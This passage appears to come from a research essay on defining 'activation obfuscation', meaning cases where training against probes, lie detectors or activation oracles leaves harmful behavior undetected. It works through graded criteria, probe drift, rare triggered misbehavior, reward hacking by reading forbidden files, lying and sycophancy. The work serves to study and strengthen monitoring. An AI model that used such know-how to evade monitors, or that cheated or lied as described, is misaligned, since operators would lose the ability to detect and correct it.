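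Libon and colleagues provide a test of this kind for the harmfulness runs. They trained several of their safer Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. One model's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. Harmless conversations could not have taught the first model to write detailed harmful answers, so it must have kept that ability while producing evasions and broken text. The researchers suggest that further training may have overridden the small update that made the model safer, but did not test this.

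### A graded clause

A yes-or-no clause requires researchers to decide how much quality a behavior can lose before it no longer counts as the same behavior. A graded version instead measures how often the model succeeds without detection:

P(undetected and usable) = P(undetected) × P(usable, given undetected).

StrongREJECT has a similar structure, since it multiplies willingness to answer by the quality of the answer. Nikolić and colleagues likewise report separately how often a model answers and how often its answers are correct.

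In this invented example, training against a monitor halves the quality of a model's harmful answers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that go undetected | 10% | 60% |
| Undetected answers that are usable | 80% | 40% |
| Answers that are both | 8% | 24% |

This case would not meet the yes-or-no clause under any reasonable tolerance, because the share of undetected answers that are usable has halved. It would therefore not count as obfuscation, even though the operator is worse off because answers that are both undetected and usable are three times as frequent as before.

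The product of answer quality and the chance of going undetected rises whenever that chance grows by a larger factor than quality shrinks. If quality halves, the chance of going undetected has to more than double, which is impossible if the monitor already missed at least half of the harmful answers. A loss of quality therefore offers more protection when the original monitor was poor.

The graded clause also helps with the fixed-probe runs, where the behavior weakened but did not stop. After training against a fixed linear probe, Llama's StrongREJECT score on the 40 separate requests fell from 0.76 to 0.53. The probe eventually stopped flagging Llama's harmful answers during that kind of training. If it also flagged none of the answers to these 40 requests, and if the average score roughly approximates the chance of a usable answer, the product was 0.76 times the share of harmful answers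 the probe missed before training, and 0.53 after. The product therefore rose if the probe caught more than about 30% of harmful answers before training, which is likely for a probe with an AUROC of 0.89.

Calculating the product requires recording both outcomes for each answer, not just the overall rates. If 60 of 100 answers go undetected and 40 of the 100 are usable, multiplying the rates gives 24 answers that are both undetected and usable, but the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 40.

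The product describes a single attempt, and repeated attempts can make the difference larger. Suppose that a model keeps trying until it either succeeds undetected or triggers the monitor, and that each attempt is independent. Its chance of succeeding first is

P(undetected and usable) / [P(undetected and usable) + P(detected)].

In the example, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.90), or about 8%, before training and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.40), or about 38%, afterward. Undetected failures do little to protect the operator here, because the model can try again.

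The product can also change after measurement. If later training restored the hidden quality but not the monitor, 80% of undetected answers would again be usable, and the share of all answers that were both undetected and usable would double from 24% to 48%.

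## Cases the clause sorts wrongly

A graded clause still misclassifies cases if researchers misidentify the behavior, average it over the wrong requests, or attribute a fault in the monitor to the model. Each case below is a counterexample to at least one of the three readings (concept presence, target behavior and full function).

### The same words with a changed belief

Suppose a model writing press statements for a politician claims that the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5%. The true figure was 11.4%, and the model gives a figure above 5% whenever someone asks it neutrally. A lie detector flags the statements. Further training on false documents then makes the model put the rate below 5% in every context, including its neutral answers. It writes the same statements as before, but the detector stops flagging them.

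The model is now mistaken rather than lying, so the detector has not failed. *Truthful AI* (2021) already pointed out that a lie detector looks for a mismatch between a system's statements and its beliefs, so a deluded system could make many false statements without setting it off.

If B counts false statements, the target behavior persists and the case wrongly qualifies as obfuscation. Someone who judged whether the concept was present from the text alone would make the same mistake. The full-function reading classifies the case correctly, but only if the comparison includes neutral questions, because the press statements are identical.

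The best repair is to make B depend on belief as well as on the statement. MASK, the honesty test mentioned earlier, measures the two separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it, and inaccuracy as holding a belief that differs from the truth. Each of the 1,500 examples pairs a proposition whose answer is known with a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false. To measure belief, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about the proposition three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions about related details. A language model converts each response into a position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions.

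In the poverty example, MASK would give these results:

| | Neutral answers | Press statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Above 5% | Below 5% | Lie |
| After training, with a false belief | Below 5% | Below 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| After training, with no stable belief | Inconsistent | Below 5% | No belief, so not a lie |

MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so it would rise in both of the later rows. This matters when developers train against a lie detector, because a model can remove the mismatch between its statement and its belief by changing the belief. A higher score is reassuring only if accuracy on the neutral questions has not fallen and the model has not lost stable beliefs.

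MASK's labels contain errors. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic results agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o about its own earlier responses, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie, and its self-reports matched MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, but MASK only requires a belief in an operational sense, meaning a consistent answer when nothing pushes the model toward a falsehood.

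Asking the neutral questions in a separate conversation creates a harder problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's answer elsewhere may still be sincere. For this reason, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that cite new evidence, but real users often cite new evidence. Asking again in the same conversation would help, although the model may stay in the role the prompt gave it.

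In one of MASK's six categories, the prompt supplies the facts and encourages the model to give the user a false account. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that this category needs no belief questions. The supplied facts are enough to tell whether the model's statement contradicts them, but Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that follows such a prompt intends to deceive anyone or is playing a part.

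The opposite change is also a problem. A model that sincerely repeats a falsehood may later learn the truth but keep repeating the falsehood. Its words stay the same and the lie detector flags nothing before or after, so comparing flags would show no change, even though the detector now misses every lie.

### Drift without pressure to conceal

A probe can weaken because developers trained the model on something unrelated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often this happens. Duan fitted linear probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then kept the probes fixed while the models went through 12 kinds of routine update. The updates included quantization and fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, on general instructions, safety or the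 removal of personal details.

| Update | Probe tests | Lost at least 0.05 AUROC | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | None |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Duan fixed both cutoffs before the main run. The tests are not independent, since they reuse the same models at six layers with five probes each, and the two ordinary LoRA rows fail in almost the same places. But the gap between quantization and fine-tuning appears in both models. Probes refitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information had survived.

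Across all updates, the harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.10 in recall at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 0.024 in AUROC.

Other results vary widely. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set, XSTest, which pairs alarming but harmless requests with harmful ones. Duan also used XSTest for the refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four, with large losses in 7.9% of tests compared with 57.1% for personal information. The two studies' results on XSTest therefore agree, and how much a probe drifts seems to depend heavily on what it detects.

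Duan's benchmark tests probes on labeled text, so it shows that monitors fail but not whether each model's behavior persists. If a model answers harmful requests as often after fine-tuning as before, the case counts as obfuscation under the concept-presence and target-behavior readings, even though training never rewarded the model for evading the probe. The case fails the full-function condition, but only because fine-tuning changed some of the model's other responses, a change unrelated to concealment.

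Many people would object to calling this obfuscation. One response is to require that training or an attacker's search rewarded low monitor scores. This would exclude drift and include the fixed-probe runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. But checking this requires training records, which an operator who downloads a model may not have. Pressure can also be indirect. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that triggers the fewest flags, the choice favors evasion even though no training run used the monitor.

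A stricter definition would require intent. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, an opossum plays dead as a reflex, and a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. To place a model on this scale, researchers must show how its behavior would change if its audience had different beliefs. Smith and colleagues argue that questions about a model's beliefs and goals are hard to settle and may have no definite answer for current models. Models trained against a fixed probe most resemble the stick insect, so requiring intent would exclude the clearest measured cases of harmful answers going undetected.

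It is better to define obfuscation by its outcome and report the cause separately. An operator faces the same undetected behavior whatever the cause, and can check the outcome without knowing how the model was trained. To estimate how much each cause contributed, researchers can use the control run described earlier, which leaves out the monitor. If a probe's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.84 in the control run and to 0.60 in the monitored run (invented numbers), drift accounts for 0.06 of the loss and pressure from the monitor for about 0.24.

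The cause of a probe's failure also affects how it can be repaired. Duan collected the activations of the original and updated models on the same unlabeled prompts, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the result. In 216 further tests, 111 probes needed repair, and all of them met Duan's standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. All the updates were routine, so the result does not establish that the repair works after training against a probe.

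### Behavior on rare inputs

An average can hide both the loss of a rare behavior and its survival. Suppose that one request in 1,000 contains a trigger, such as the name of a particular company. The invented table shows how often two models misbehave before and after training:

| | Ordinary requests | Trigger requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before | 0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Model A after | 0% | 0% | 0% |
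| Model B before | 60% | 100% | 60.04% |
| Model B after | 0% | 100% | 0.1% |

Model A has completely stopped misbehaving, but its average has dropped by only 0.1 percentage points, so with a tolerance of 1 point the target behavior would count as preserved. The same tolerance would also overlook a model that had just acquired the behavior. Model B's average has fallen by 60 points, so the behavior would count as gone, although it continues on every request that contains the trigger. If a monitor misses those requests, the clause would classify Model B as a success.

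The full-function reading would catch both changes if applied exactly, but not if applied only on average. Concept presence applies to one case at a time and correctly classifies any trigger request that researchers find.

Real misbehavior can be rarer than one in 1,000. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models answer real past conversations before release to estimate how often the models would misbehave. One of the 20 categories was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

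At the higher rate, a test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 70% chance of containing no cases. The two rates differ by a factor of 21 but by only 0.03 percentage points, so they would count as equal under a tolerance of 1 percentage point. For rare behavior, the tolerance should therefore be a ratio. Williams and colleagues report most of their errors as a ratio of the larger rate to the smaller.

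Rare behavior matters because deployed models answer so many requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the probability of at least one case in n requests as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the chance that request i produces the behavior. If every pᵢ is one in a million, the behavior has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a 1,000-request test but a 63% chance of appearing in a million requests.

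The best repair is to specify the distribution of requests and report important types separately. With 500 trigger requests, a researcher would see Model A drop from 100% to 0% and Model B stay at 100%. The researcher could still compute an overall rate by weighting each type by how common it is.

This does not work if nobody knows the trigger. A method from Jones and colleagues partly helps. It estimates each request's chance of producing the behavior, even when a single response looks safe, and extrapolates from the highest values. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. But the method assumes test and real requests come from the same distribution, so it offers little protection against a kind of trigger the test never samples.

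### Outcome, act or text

Two responses can reach the same result by different routes, and researchers have to decide which differences matter. In Fel and colleagues' number puzzle, a model could earn the full reward by opening the forbidden file or working out that the target was always the lowest number in the range. A researcher who defined the behavior as solving the puzzle would find no change when a model switched from cheating to the honest method. If a monitor for cheating then stopped flagging the model, the case would wrongly count as obfuscation.

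Defining the behavior by an act avoids this mistake, but defining it too narrowly creates another. The table compares three ways a model that used to open the file might change. The first two are hypothetical.

| Change | Same outcome? | Still opens the file? | Same text? | Still cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opens the file with a different command | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It reads a backup copy of the file instead | Yes | No | No | Yes |
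| It works out the pattern in the ranges | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the three descriptions matches the last column, but "gets the number from a source that the instructions forbid" does. It is broader than opening one file and narrower than solving the puzzle. With this definition of B, the target-behavior reading gives the right verdict in every row. Concept presence does too if the concept is cheating in this sense. The full-function condition fails in every row, so it cannot distinguish the honest solution from the dishonest ones.

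Sometimes the target behavior is best defined by its outcome. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarizes loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides on them. The training data rewarded favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored backgrounds more critically. If the target behavior is defined as mentioning nationality, it has disappeared, but the biased decisions continue. As with the earlier résumé example, the sensible test is to change only the nationality and compare the decisions.

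The amount of computation required also influences the choice of measure. In tests of whether models would give dangerous chemical instructions, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence, the probability of its key word, and the share of sampled responses that contained that word anywhere. Computing the sentence's probability takes a single pass through the model. Sampling many responses takes much more computation but comes closer to measuring what they wanted to know. A model that merely reworded its instructions could give the exact sentence a probability close to zero without being any safer.

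Researchers who choose B case by case could pick whichever description gives the verdict they want. To guard against this, they can fix the description before training and check it against examples like those in the table, including at least one harmless way to get the same result.

### A fault in the monitor

Some monitors are language models, and their own training can damage them. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as which secret word the other model was trained to hint at. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each version learned to give clues to one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. The researchers then trained oracles on activations from different versions and asked them for the word.

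These are the results for models that learned to give helpful clues and trained only on the game:

| The oracle's training activations came from | Oracle names the word | Oracle names the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on data from one game-playing model became worst at reporting the secret word that was always present during that training. Linear probes could still identify the secret word from the game-playing models' activations with at least 98% accuracy in every condition, compared with 17% by chance. Probes could also find the word inside the failing oracles. When the researchers removed the oracles' training updates from layers 18 to 23, the correct word became much more likely again, so the fault was in how the oracles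 turned the information into an answer.

If an operator replaces the first oracle with the third, the monitor's success drops from 94% to 35%, even though the monitored model has not changed. The model's full function and target behavior are the same, so the case counts as obfuscation under both of those readings. It does not count under the concept-presence reading, but only because the secret word does not appear in the text, which is a poor reason to clear the model.

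The objection is that the model's activations are identical under both oracles, so nothing has obscured them. Requiring the same monitor, or at least the same fitting procedure, on both sides of the comparison fixes this. If an operator updates the model and the oracle together, they can locate the fault by running the old oracle on the new model's activations and the new oracle on the old model's. A failure that occurs only with the new oracle suggests that the oracle is at fault.

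The probes identified the secret word almost perfectly even when the model was answering unrelated questions, such as 15 times 27. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that this shows a lasting trace of the training, not that the model uses the word to do arithmetic. A monitor that lost the trace during arithmetic would therefore not be missing any behavior. It would take a test such as amnesic probing to show that the model uses the word.

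The trace may not even represent the word. The researchers trained and tested the probes on different examples from the same 20 fine-tuned models, so a probe could score well by using general features that distinguish each model from the others. A stricter test would hold out whole models. In a further check, probes fitted to models trained one way often worked on models trained another way, which suggests that the word itself has some common representation, but that check did not include the unrelated questions.

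### A repaired definition

These repairs can go into a single definition. A changed model M′ shows activation obfuscation of a concept, relative to a comparison model M, if both of these conditions hold on the same distribution of requests:

r(M′) ≥ r(M) − m

d(M′) < d(M) − k.

Here r is the rate of the target behavior, d measures how well the monitor detects that behavior, and m and k are tolerances the researchers fix in advance. For rare behavior, the first condition should use a ratio instead of a difference. The labels used to compute r and d must come from a source other than the monitor. The monitor must be at the same level of the five-level scheme for both models. Pressure and intent are not part of the definition, so a report should give the cause separately. If any of these items is missing, the verdict is undetermined.

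The sycophancy experiment by Fel and colleagues is an example. DPO on their preference data normally makes OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic, and their penalty discouraged the model from relying on a sycophancy direction. The tolerances in the table are invented.

| Item | Sycophancy experiment |
|---|---|
| Concept | Giving up an answer because the user objects |
| Ground truth | A record of the answers before and after the objection |
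| Monitor | The original sycophancy direction, unchanged |
| Comparison model | The same DPO training without the penalty |
| Requests | Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each followed by an objection |
| Behavior measure | Share of answers that change |
| Tolerances | 5 percentage points for behavior, 0.05 AUROC for detection |

The penalty kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and far below its level after ordinary DPO. The run therefore fails the first condition and is not a case of obfuscation.

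If the comparison were the model before DPO, the behavior would count as preserved and the verdict would depend on the monitor. The reported drop in the original direction's AUROC was 0.05, equal to the tolerance, so rounding could put the actual drop on either side. A refitted linear probe still separated the two kinds of response perfectly, so there is no obfuscation at that level under either comparison. Researchers would need the original direction's AUROC after ordinary DPO to find out how much of its decline was drift.

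The weakest item is the ground truth. A user's objection is also evidence, so a model that changes its answer may have been persuaded by it. A sycophancy monitor should flag the change only if the model gave in to the user instead, but the record of answers can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers would have to ask the question again neutrally after the objection, as in MASK. If the model returned to its first answer, it had only been agreeing with the user.
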